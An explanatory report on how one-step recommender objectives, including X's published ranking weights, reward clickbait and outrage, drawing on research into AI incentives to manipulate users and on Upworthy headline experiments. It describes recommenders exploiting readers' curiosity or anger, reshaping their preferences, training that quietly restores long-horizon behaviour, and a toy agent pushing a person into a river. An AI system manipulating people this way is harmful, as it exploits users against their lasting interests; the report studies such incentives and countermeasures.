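# How one-step objectives reward clickbait and outrage: manipulating the immediate response

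## What is a one-step objective, and how does a recommender use it?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or articles a person sees. Social networks, video sites, online shops and news apps all use one because they hold far more material than any visitor could look through. X (formerly Twitter), for example, opens on a recommended feed called "For You", which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow.

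A recommender needs a goal it can compute. Programmers can't directly code "show people what is worth their time", so companies use reactions they can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, which are usually called engagement. A *one-step objective*, which engineers also call myopic, is a training goal that counts only the response to the current recommendation. If a video app with a one-step objective shows someone a cooking clip, the clip succeeds if she watches it, regardless of whether she opens the app again tomorrow or has different tastes in a year.

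### One post's way through a feed

Take a post from a town library announcing that it will now open on Sundays, and a reader who follows the library. When she opens her feed, the system collects candidates, meaning posts it might show her, and the library's notice is among them. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for this reader and this post, the chance of each reaction that the designers have chosen to track. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the products and puts the post with the highest total first:

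score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the actions". The company sets the weights, which in the simplest design are the same for everybody, while the probabilities differ from reader to reader. Reactions that signal annoyance get negative weights.

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −40 for tapping "not interested". (These weights and the probabilities below are invented.) For the library's notice, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested". The competing post for the top place is from a stranger, who declares that people who still use libraries are stealing from taxpayers. For the stranger's post, the model predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.6% chance of "not interested".

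Library notice: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) − (40 × 0.002) = 0.12

Taunt: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) − (40 × 0.006) = 0.30

So the taunt ranks first. The reader is less than half as likely to like it as the notice and three times as likely to dismiss it, but the replies more than make up for that. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. With a reply weight of 2 instead of 10, the notice would score 0.04 and the taunt −0.10, so the notice would rank first. A reply also adds the same amount whether it is grateful or furious, unless the designers have found a way to tell the two apart.

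### X's ranking code

X runs a system of this form, and outsiders can read much of it. The company published a first version of the current code on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), but left out the weights. It released them on August 13, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes them in detail in Russian.

Candidate posts on X come from two main places. One component keeps recent posts from followed accounts in memory. Another searches posts from other accounts. One neural network turns the reader's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the reader's. Filters remove duplicates, posts the reader has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked. A few thousand candidates enter, 50 survive the scoring and 35 reach the screen, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a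 walkthrough whose writer read the August code with the help of AI.

The scoring model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from an early version of its Grok language model. It takes in the reader's record of likes, replies and shares along with the candidate posts, and puts out a probability for each action. In the code's documentation of May 15, X (2026) lists fifteen: like, reply, repost, quote, click, click on the author's profile, view a video, expand a photo, share, dwell on the post, follow the author, tap "not interested", block the author, mute the author, and report. The August version makes finer distinctions, for example between sharing by direct message and sharing by copied link, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number of predictions at about sixty. The main weights in that version were these:

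| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights in this table multiply the chance that one particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. X's developers added a note explaining this the next day, Antipov writes, after people had divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that a single report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about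 0.012. The same caution applies to the claim, repeated by Social Media Today, that copying a link is worth forty likes. The weight is forty times as large, but few people copy links, so link copying typically adds much less to a score than the ratio suggests.

X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. A further step spreads out similar posts. X gives up a little predicted engagement here for variety.

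The formula isn't new, either. When Twitter published an earlier version of its code in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found the same weighted sum of predicted probabilities in it. He likened it to Facebook's in a post that NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reproduced. The table shows the numbers in the formula for one month, but platforms adjust them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out, and X has already changed how it weights replies to friends' posts.

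The transformer is trained only to predict reactions, so correctly predicting that nobody will reply counts as a success. The objective enters at the next stage, where the system favours engaging posts by sorting on the weighted sum. But the effects of the two stages are hard to separate, because X says it has removed every hand-written rule about which features make a post relevant, and the model can use any pattern in past reactions that helps it predict a reply. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann said that nobody at the company needs to write an instruction to promote anger if the model has learned from its data that anger draws reactions. This was his expert opinion from reading the code, and he had no measurements of the feed.

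### The horizon

X's score looks back, through the reader's history, but it does not look forward. It has no term for what she will do tomorrow as a result of what she sees today. The *horizon* of a system is the number of steps whose rewards it takes into account when it chooses, counting the current recommendation as the first. Write r₁ for the reward from the current recommendation, r₂ for the reward from the next one, and so on. A system with a one-step objective picks whatever gives the highest expected r₁. A system with horizon H picks whatever gives the highest expected value of

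r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

Designers often shrink the later terms by multiplying r₂ by a number γ between 0 and 1, r₃ by γ², and so on. Setting γ to zero gives the one-step objective.

In the library example, suppose the horizon is two visits and a return visit tomorrow is worth 0.60. The reader has a 90% chance of returning after the library's notice, but only a 50% chance after the taunt, which puts her off the app. Adding the expected value of the return visit gives the notice 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66 and the taunt 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, so looking one visit ahead is enough to rank the notice first.

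The taunt could instead make her into somebody who likes a fight online, so that she returns with a probability of 90% and tomorrow's visit, full of replies, is worth 1.20. The taunt would then be worth 0.30 + 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.38 in total, and most of that would come from having changed her. A system with a longer horizon would gain from such a change. A one-step system shows her the taunt in both cases, because it counts only the immediate 0.30.

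A company with a one-step score can still consider long-term effects when it chooses the weights. It could test several sets of weights and keep the set that brings the most people back over a month, though the software itself would remain myopic. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites one reason from the code for X's weights, which is that rare actions need larger weights to affect the score at all.

### Clicks, dwell time and ratings

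The formula works with any response that a company can record. Clicks are the oldest such response and the easiest to record. The click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it, so a headline that 1,000 people see and 30 click has a rate of 3%. Readers click before seeing the article, so a click is a response to the preview.

Dwell time is how long a person stays on an item, or the watch time for a video. Because it is measured after the click, it partly reflects the content itself. At X's August weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced models that would predict viewing time better and find posts that people read to the end, but the company has not disclosed how much weight these will have relative to the older signals.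 IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* observed that both a useful explanation and a heated argument may hold a reader's attention.

An error at X showed how closely a feed depends on its measurements. Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste care au invadat rețeaua* reports that Musk admitted the iPhone app had been counting the time people spent on videos twice, and that he expected the fix to reduce the number of poor clips in people's feeds. The app recorded a four-second stop as eight seconds, so the feed ranked videos as if people had spent twice as long on them, though nobody had started to enjoy them more.

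The third kind of response is a rating, such as stars, a thumb up or down, or an answer to a survey question. A rating states the person's judgement of the item, whereas the company has to infer that judgement from a click or a long look. But few people give ratings. X's "not interested" button is a crude rating, and it has a large weight in the score for the same reason that reports do. Using ratings does not by itself lengthen the system's horizon. A system that picks each film to get the highest rating from the viewer right after watching is as myopic as one that picks headlines for clicks.

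### Passing impulses and lasting preferences

Clickbait is a headline or preview designed to get clicks, often by withholding or exaggerating what follows. "You won't believe what this town found under its swimming pool" is clickbait if the article describes an old water pipe. Ragebait is content that somebody makes or promotes because it provokes angry reactions. The taunt about library users would be ragebait if its author had no view on libraries and wanted the replies.

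Both work by setting off a *momentary state*, a passing condition such as curiosity or anger that drives the immediate response. A person's *lasting preferences* are what she wants across many occasions. The reader who clicks on the swimming pool headline is curious for about ten seconds. If asked on a quiet evening what she would like in her feed over the coming month, she would probably not ask for more headlines of that kind. The momentary state and the lasting preferences often agree. A parent may open a story about the local school out of curiosity and be glad of it for weeks, and some things deserve an angry reply. But the one-step score counts only the reaction, so a click from a reader who will be glad of the story adds as much as a click from one who will feel cheated by it.

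This report tests the claim that ignoring the future removes one incentive for a recommender to manipulate people but leaves another. The recommender would no longer be rewarded for changing what people will want later, which is why some people hope that short horizons will make it safer. It would still be rewarded for provoking passing impulses, because they produce the response that the system measures.

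## Why does ignoring the future leave a reason to exploit the present?

A news app judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its readers or by changing them until they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the danger that a learning system will do the latter. "Distributional shift" is a change in the data that a system meets, and it is "auto-induced" when the system's own output causes it. Inflammatory articles, for example, may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience with narrower tastes, or they may make the readers who stay more interested in inflammatory articles. Either change raises the app's accuracy score, just as learning more about its readers would.

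### The case for a short horizon

Penalising the system for changing people in bad ways would require somebody to specify which changes are bad and how bad each one is. Krueger and colleagues consider that intractable in real settings and work on the system's incentives instead. A short horizon is the simplest tool for this, because a one-step system gets no reward from the later clicks that a change in somebody's tastes would bring. It lets a designer remove the reward for a whole class of strategies without thinking of each one.

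They describe such a case with four terms. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's performance. It is *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* if a system with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. It is *pursued* if the system engages in the behaviour. For a myopic news app, the incentive to reshape readers is present, since reshaped readers would click more predictably, but the short horizon hides it.

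A myopic app may still change somebody's mind, by accident or by showing her a well-argued article, since hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues see this as a merit, because a system that acted to keep people's preferences fixed would also be objectionable.

### Retraining can bring the future back

Making a system myopic is harder than it looks. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns the program half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next by a full point. A program that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Defection is the desired result because a program that counts only the present round should defect every time. Programs that the researchers trained in the ordinary way,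 with no weight on future rewards, did so.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems. It trains many copies side by side and compares them at intervals. Each time, it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the copies often cooperated. The reward was the same, and each copy still learned only from the present round. But copies that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores when they were compared, because of their own earlier moves, so the method kept them.

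This happened even when the comparison came after every round, probably because a copy that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, and so starts in a better position. Q-learning, another standard method, had the same problem without a population. In three of five runs with no weight on the future, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which readers become more interested in the topics of articles they see, and return more often when what they see matches their interests. Twenty recommenders learned in parallel, with a round of selection every ten steps. They became accurate sooner than recommenders trained without selection, and their readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak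 learners cannot find the opportunity to exploit it. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows how selection affects drift but not how much real readers change.

A countermeasure called context swapping keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from its earlier actions. It reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

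Companies regularly retrain recommenders and keep the versions that do best. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can make a system that looks myopic act as if it planned ahead. Suppose a video site predicts how long each candidate video would keep the viewer watching over the whole session, as YouTube did in 2016, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. The software makes one choice at a time, without planning. The site then refits the predictor on records of what happened and deploys it again. The refitted predictor estimates each video's long-term value under the latest version of the system, and picking the video with the highest estimate improves on that version. If the estimates are accurate enough, repeating the cycle leads to the same choices that a full long-term planner would make.

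In practice the estimates are rough and audiences change, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how far this happens in real systems. They suggest treating a recommender's horizon as the longest horizon of any measure it optimises. A designer who wants a myopic system would therefore have to measure responses over a short period, and also watch how the company chooses between versions. The rest of this argument assumes the designer has done both, so that nothing beyond the current response affects the system.

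### The path inside a single step

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to check what such a system still has reason to influence. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a means by which it raises its reward. Formally, the incentive exists on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

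E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the reward, E is the expected value given what the system has observed, and d is some decision the system could have made. On the left side, X takes the value it would have had under d, while the system's actual decision still has all its other effects. If the two sides differ, part of the reward depends on how the system's actual decision affected X.

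Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the reward. Even with such a chain, whether the incentive exists in a given case depends on the numbers. The diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is or how two incentives compare.

Their own example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence them. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but she held them before the system chose any posts, so its choice can't affect them. They add that an emotional user may be easier to predict, so a recommender might raise its click rate with posts that induce strong emotions.

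An emotion can do this within seconds. For a single headline, two chains matter:

item → momentary state → click now

item → lasting preferences → clicks later

A one-step objective does not reward later clicks, so it removes the incentive to change users' lasting preferences, as supporters of short horizons say. It leaves the incentive to manipulate their momentary state, because a headline can provoke curiosity and get a click before the next recommendation. Shortening the horizon cannot remove this incentive, since even the shortest useful horizon includes the current response.

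Suppose a reader clicks a plain headline 5% of the time and a bait headline 8% of the time. (The click rates here and below are invented.) Imagine that the bait stays on the screen but the reader is only as curious as the plain headline would have made her. If she would then click 5% of the time, the bait's whole advantage came from the extra curiosity, and the system has an instrumental control incentive on her curiosity. If she would still click 8% of the time, perhaps because the bait mentions the town where she grew up, the system gained nothing by making her more curious. Most real headlines probably fall between these two cases.

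A comedy clip sets off the same kind of chain. It amuses the viewer, and her amusement keeps her watching. Few people would complain about that, so an incentive to affect somebody's momentary state is not bad in itself.

### Scoring clicks by the reader's original opinions

Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign of their post recommender. A separate model, trained on the user's preferences, predicts which posts she would click, and the system is rewarded for these predicted clicks instead of the real ones. If a post changes her opinions, her real clicks change but the reward does not, so the system no longer has an incentive to change her opinions. It still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that suit her.

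For the redesign to work, the predictor must estimate what the *original* user would click, without mixing in the effect of posts she read earlier. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered that post on its own.

Offering posts one at a time removes the influence of earlier posts, but each post can still influence the person who sees it. Somebody who sees only "You won't believe what this town found under its swimming pool" all day will still become curious and click. The click is recorded in the training data, and the predictor learns that such headlines get clicks. A system that is rewarded based on those predictions will favour bait for as long as the predictor rates it highly.

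In the redesigned diagram, the system no longer has an incentive to influence the reader's real curiosity, because that curiosity no longer affects the reward. It still shows her the bait, because the predictor has learned how curiosity affected past clicks. For bait, then, the redesign removes the incentive from the diagram but not the behaviour. The proof is still sound, but it concerns changes in opinion over a series of posts, and the diagram doesn't represent a state that arises and takes effect within one showing.

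Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Their method trains the system on the effect its action has on the reward through every route except the delicate one. To compute this, the designer replaces the delicate variable with the value it would have had under some harmless default action. The redesign above, which freezes a model of the user's original preferences, is a special case.

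They illustrate the method with a machine that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, beside a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the designer scores every plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the machine takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the machine will take the short way.

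Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating the readers' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, the method reduced preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because readers in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same things. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

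A designer could declare curiosity or anger delicate and apply the same method within one step. In the example above, the bait headline would then earn credit only for the clicks it would get if the reader stayed as calm as the plain headline leaves her. That rate might be 5%, which would remove the bait's advantage. To calculate it, though, the designer needs to know how people respond to a bait headline that doesn't make them curious. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can identify path-specific effects over one time step, though generally not over several. But such an experiment would have to measure curiosity, which a click log does not record.

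### What a longer horizon changes

If bait puts readers off in the long run, a system that looks further ahead might avoid it. Carroll and colleagues analyse this in a version of the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that makes a series of choices. The standard model fixes the reward for each action, but in their version the reward depends on the person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. When they discuss how far ahead a system looks, they mostly consider one that adds up the rewards from every step, each as the person judges it at the time. Recommenders that add up clicks over time work roughly this way.

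In one of their examples, a system can show news or clickbait to a user who is either normal or disillusioned. Clickbait earns more immediate reward from a normal user, but it makes her disillusioned about the quality of the recommendations, which lowers the reward the system can earn later. A system with a horizon of one step shows the normal user clickbait, while one that has a longer horizon and replans at each step shows her news.

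Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons reduce harmful influence, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of the horizon. One is its effect on what the system can do. If a form of influence takes twenty steps to carry out, a system trained with a ten-step horizon will never carry it out during training, so it cannot learn that doing so increases its reward.

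The length of the horizon also affects whether influencing someone is worth an initial loss. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. It loses 100 points the first time, because Bob hates the idea, but the exposure turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at 100. He returns to his old views if the exposure stops. Leaving him alone earns 10 points per step. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so the system gains by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for simple cases where actions have predictable effects and the person can never change back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influence becomes the best choice once the horizon is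 long enough.

Both of these effects are reasons to prefer short horizons. The remaining one is a reason to prefer long horizons, because a system with a short horizon can fail to account for the later losses that influence causes, as happens with clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon that removes the incentive for clickbait may also make a slower strategy feasible, such as encouraging addictive use. The incentive to influence need not steadily rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. In one artificial example, influence is worthwhile only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

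### A worked example

The reader from before clicks plain headlines 5% of the time and bait 8% of the time. After the app shows her bait once, she trusts the app less, and her click rates fall permanently to 2.5% for plain headlines and 4% for bait. A system with a horizon of one shows her bait at the first step because 8% is higher than 5%, and again at the next step because 4% is higher than 2.5%.

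With a horizon of two, the system compares pairs of headlines. The table's last column is for a more forgiving reader, whose click rate on bait falls only to 6%.

| What the system shows | Expected clicks if bait falls to 4% | Expected clicks if bait falls to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, then plain | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Plain, then bait | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Bait, then plain | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Bait, then bait | 0.120 | 0.140 |
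| Plain ten times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bait ten times | 0.44 | 0.62 |

For the less forgiving reader, the best two-step plan is a plain headline followed by bait (0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13), so the system shows a plain headline. The reader still trusts the app, so if the system then makes a new two-step plan, the sums are the same and it shows another plain headline. If it keeps replanning after each headline, it never shows the bait. If the session ended after two headlines, the system would carry out the original plan and finish with bait. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between these two meanings of "horizon", how far ahead a system plans and how long an episode lasts, because they can lead to different behaviour.

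Over ten headlines, constant bait earns 0.08 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.44 expected clicks and constant plain headlines earn 0.50, so the one-step system gets fewer clicks even though it is built to increase them. The two totals are equal after four headlines, and plain headlines pull ahead only at the fifth. A company that compared them over three headlines would therefore conclude that bait works better.

With the forgiving reader, ten bait headlines get an average of 0.08 + 9 × 0.06 = 0.62 clicks, and bait gets more clicks than plain headlines at every horizon. Under these assumptions, looking ahead helps only if a reader who no longer trusts the app clicks bait less often than a trusting reader clicks plain headlines. It helps when those rates are 4% and 5%, but makes no difference when they are 6% and 5%. The reader may feel cheated every time in both cases, but a longer horizon corrects for that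 harm only to the extent that the harm eventually reduces the system's clicks.

Scoring by original opinions has another weakness, because it removes the penalty for wearing out the reader's trust along with the reward for changing her. In the example, the original reader clicks bait 8% of the time, so a predictor frozen at that point predicts 0.08 clicks for bait at every step, however disillusioned she has become. Over ten headlines, it predicts 0.80 clicks for bait and 0.50 for plain headlines. The system therefore shows bait at any horizon, although ten bait headlines would get only 0.44 clicks from the less forgiving reader.

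Carroll and colleagues find the same thing in their clickbait problem. A system shows a normal user clickbait whether it scores everything by her initial preferences or by the preferences she would have developed without its influence. They compare the second approach to that of Farquhar and colleagues. In this problem, the user would have kept seeing ordinary news without the system's influence and would never have become disillusioned, so the system keeps scoring by the preferences of someone who still falls for clickbait.

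### Exploiting an impulse without a model of the person

A system has an incentive to do whatever would raise its reward, but it may never act on that incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list some reasons, including limited data, too little training, low capacity and a learning process that settles on a mediocre solution. They also distinguish incentives from *intent*, a term they reserve for systems that we can understand as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects an objective. Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent, but a system can exploit people's impulses without it.

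A simple click predictor might give each phrase in a headline a number based on how often headlines with that phrase got clicks. "You won't believe" gets a high number. The predictor has no variable for curiosity and no description of the reader, but if the feed sorts headlines by its predictions, it may produce much the same ranking as a system with a detailed theory of human curiosity. In the causal diagram, curiosity lies between the headline and the click, but the predictor only needs to learn which headlines tend to get clicks. X's model could learn to favour anger in the same way, as Wiedemann suggested. So even if an engineer searches a model and finds no representation of the reader's mood, the feed may still affect that mood.

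Passing impulses should also be among the easiest things for a recommender to exploit. The response arrives within seconds, every showing adds a training example, and the cause is often visible in the wording. To learn to gain clicks by changing someone's tastes, a system would have to connect a click in June with a headline from March and everything the person saw in between. So if a recommender has learned only one of these two ways of influencing people, it is more likely to be exploiting impulses. This is an inference from how such systems learn, and it needs checking against real feeds.

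Carroll, Chan and their co-authors consider it plausible that angry content and clickbait spread on social media partly because of incentives within a single time step. A recommender could learn that a post is anger-inducing or sensational and rank it higher because it brings engagement. They cite as evidence that companies have had to deliberately demote such content. They do not claim to have shown that recommenders caused the spread, and they say that network effects or supply and demand are probably at least part of the explanation. People may pass on an angry post to their friends however the feed ranks it, and publishers may write bait because readers have always bought it.

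The companies' countermeasures do not show whether ranking promoted the bait or publishers produced too much of it, because a company would need them in either case. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since a publisher who sees bait rise in the feed has a reason to write more. To isolate the recommender's share, a researcher would have to keep the available posts and the readers' connections the same and change only the rule that orders the posts.

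## Do sensational headlines win more clicks?

The worked example above used made-up click rates of 8% for bait headlines and 5% for plain ones. If real readers clicked both equally often, a one-step system would not favour bait. Psychologists have a theory of why bait should get more clicks, and researchers have tested it using tens of thousands of experiments run by the publisher Upworthy.

### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

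Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in what she knows. His information-gap theory was meant to explain features of curiosity that he thought earlier theories had neglected: it is intense, it passes quickly, it goes with impulsive behaviour, and satisfying it tends to disappoint. These features fit the reader who clicks on the swimming pool headline and finds an article about a water pipe.

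Loewenstein compared curiosity to hunger, as Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*. A little knowledge increases the appetite for more and a lot satisfies it, so people should be most curious when they know a moderate amount. Somebody who knows almost everything about a subject has little left to find out. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* notes that people who know very little often cannot tell what they are missing.

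Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, write the theory as a formula:

curiosity about a question ∝ w × H

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". H is the person's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and w is the attention or importance she gives the question. If she thinks two possible answers are equally likely, H is 1 bit, the highest value for two answers. If she is 90% sure of one, H falls to 0.47, and at 99% it is 0.08. This fall in H explains why curiosity fades as people become sure. People are also incurious about things they know nothing about, even though their uncertainty is then as high as it can be. The formula can account for this only if w is low because the question barely catches their attention.

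Kang and colleagues tested the theory in 2009 with 40 trivia questions. Participants silently guessed each answer, then rated how curious and how confident they were. Curiosity peaked at medium confidence. In a second experiment, people were more willing to wait or spend tokens to see an answer when they were more curious about it. Spitzer and colleagues replicated the first result with 43 people and the same questions. They also found that ratings of an answer's importance predicted curiosity better than confidence did.

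The level of confidence at which people are most curious can change, however. Spitzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Dubey and Griffiths in which some participants learned that every question was equally likely to return in a later round with rewards for right answers. They most wanted the answers they were least confident about.

Headline writers can deliberately tell readers just enough to notice that something is missing. Publishers call this style a "curiosity gap", although they don't measure what any reader knows. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) gives an example from Upworthy, where a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after the site renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". Few people had heard of Zach Wahls, so the original caption gave them nothing to wonder about.

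### How Upworthy tested headlines

Upworthy started in 2012 and was reaching about 50 million people a month by 2014. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the site tested its articles before promoting them. Writers and editors made several "packages" for the same article, each with a headline and an image. When somebody opened a page on the site, the software chose one of the packages at random, showed it as a link to the article, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The site ran only one experiment at a time. Editors watched the running totals, decided when to stop, and chose a package to use across the site, usually the one in the lead.

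Readers were shown packages at random, and every package led to the same article, so a difference in click rates too large to be luck must come from the package. Researchers can isolate the headline's effect by comparing packages with the same image.

Upworthy's software measured headlines only by their immediate clicks, so the tests show which headlines a one-step objective would favour, although the software did not choose stories for each reader as a recommender does. The archive covers January 2013 to April 2015 and contains 32,487 experiments, with 150,817 packages, about 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks.

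### Negative words

The best-known study of these data is *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). The researchers registered their predictions after looking at a small pilot sample, then tested them on 22,743 further trials. Many trials had varied only the image, so the researchers removed those with a single headline, which left 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines. The average click-through rate was 1.39% and the median was 1.07%. The rates were low partly because Upworthy sometimes put the test link at the bottom of a page, and the software counted a showing even if the visitor never scrolled down to it.

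Robertson and colleagues counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. At the average rate, 10,000 showings bring 139 clicks, so one more negative word raises that to about 142 and one more positive word lowers it to about 138.

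The effect is small, but it held up when the researchers used other dictionaries and adjusted for headline length and complexity. Upworthy also marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its readers were presumably not looking for negative news.

The researchers then looked at words associated with four emotions. They had predicted that anger, fear and sadness would increase clicks and that joy would reduce them. The last column of the table shows how the odds of a click changed when the share of words for an emotion rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between headlines.

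| Words associated with | Prediction | Change in odds of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More clicks | +0.7% |
| Anger | More clicks | No detectable change |
| Fear | More clicks | −0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer clicks | −0.9% |

Two of the four predictions failed. Headlines with fear words got fewer clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive, though the margin of error allows only a very small effect in either direction. Headlines with moral language also got fewer clicks. In a more exploratory analysis of 24 blends of emotions, outrage and disapproval were among those associated with more clicks. This is weaker evidence because the advance predictions were about the four basic emotions. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may affect sharing, which other people can see, more than private clicks.

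In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) analysed the same archive by comparing 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for one story with one image, to see which kinds of words were more common in the headline with the higher click rate. Negative words again helped, but positive words had no significant effect, so the penalty for positive words is less certain. Counting words is also a crude way to measure tone. "Pretty", the second most common positive word in Robertson and colleagues' sample, probably means "fairly" in many headlines. Gligorić and colleagues checked for this problem by leaving out the most frequent emotional words one at a time, and their conclusions stayed the same.

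A bigger doubt is whether the finding applies outside Upworthy. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why. Five accompanying experiments suggest that readers' goals matter. People looking for credible information tended to see negative language as manipulative, which made them less likely to engage, but it could add to the appeal for people looking for enjoyment.

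The 2.3% is therefore best read as a fact about Upworthy's visitors between 2013 and 2015. Even if the average effect across sites were zero, a click-maximising system would favour negative headlines if they got more clicks on its own site, because it learns from those clicks. A recommender that treats each reader separately could also use differences between individuals. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months and found lasting differences in how strongly they lean towards negative news.

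### Picking the winner

Click-through rates for headlines on the same story often differ by far more than 2.3%. In one example from Robertson and colleagues, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by the boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for one asking for twelve minutes of the reader's time in support of the troops. In the three other tests they print, the top headline got about 1.6 times as many clicks as the bottom one.

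A single negative word explains very little of such a gap. The two headlines about the military differ in subject, length, wording and how much they reveal. Gligorić and colleagues used eleven features, such as emotional words, pronouns and length, to guess which headline in a pair had won. They were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of what makes one headline beat another must lie in details these features miss.

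A system that tests headlines can use those details without identifying them, because it keeps whichever candidate gets the most clicks. This also gives it an advantage over human judgement. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) used the Upworthy tests and found that earlier research and industry advice had identified features of language that matter, but did not always predict whether they would help or hurt.

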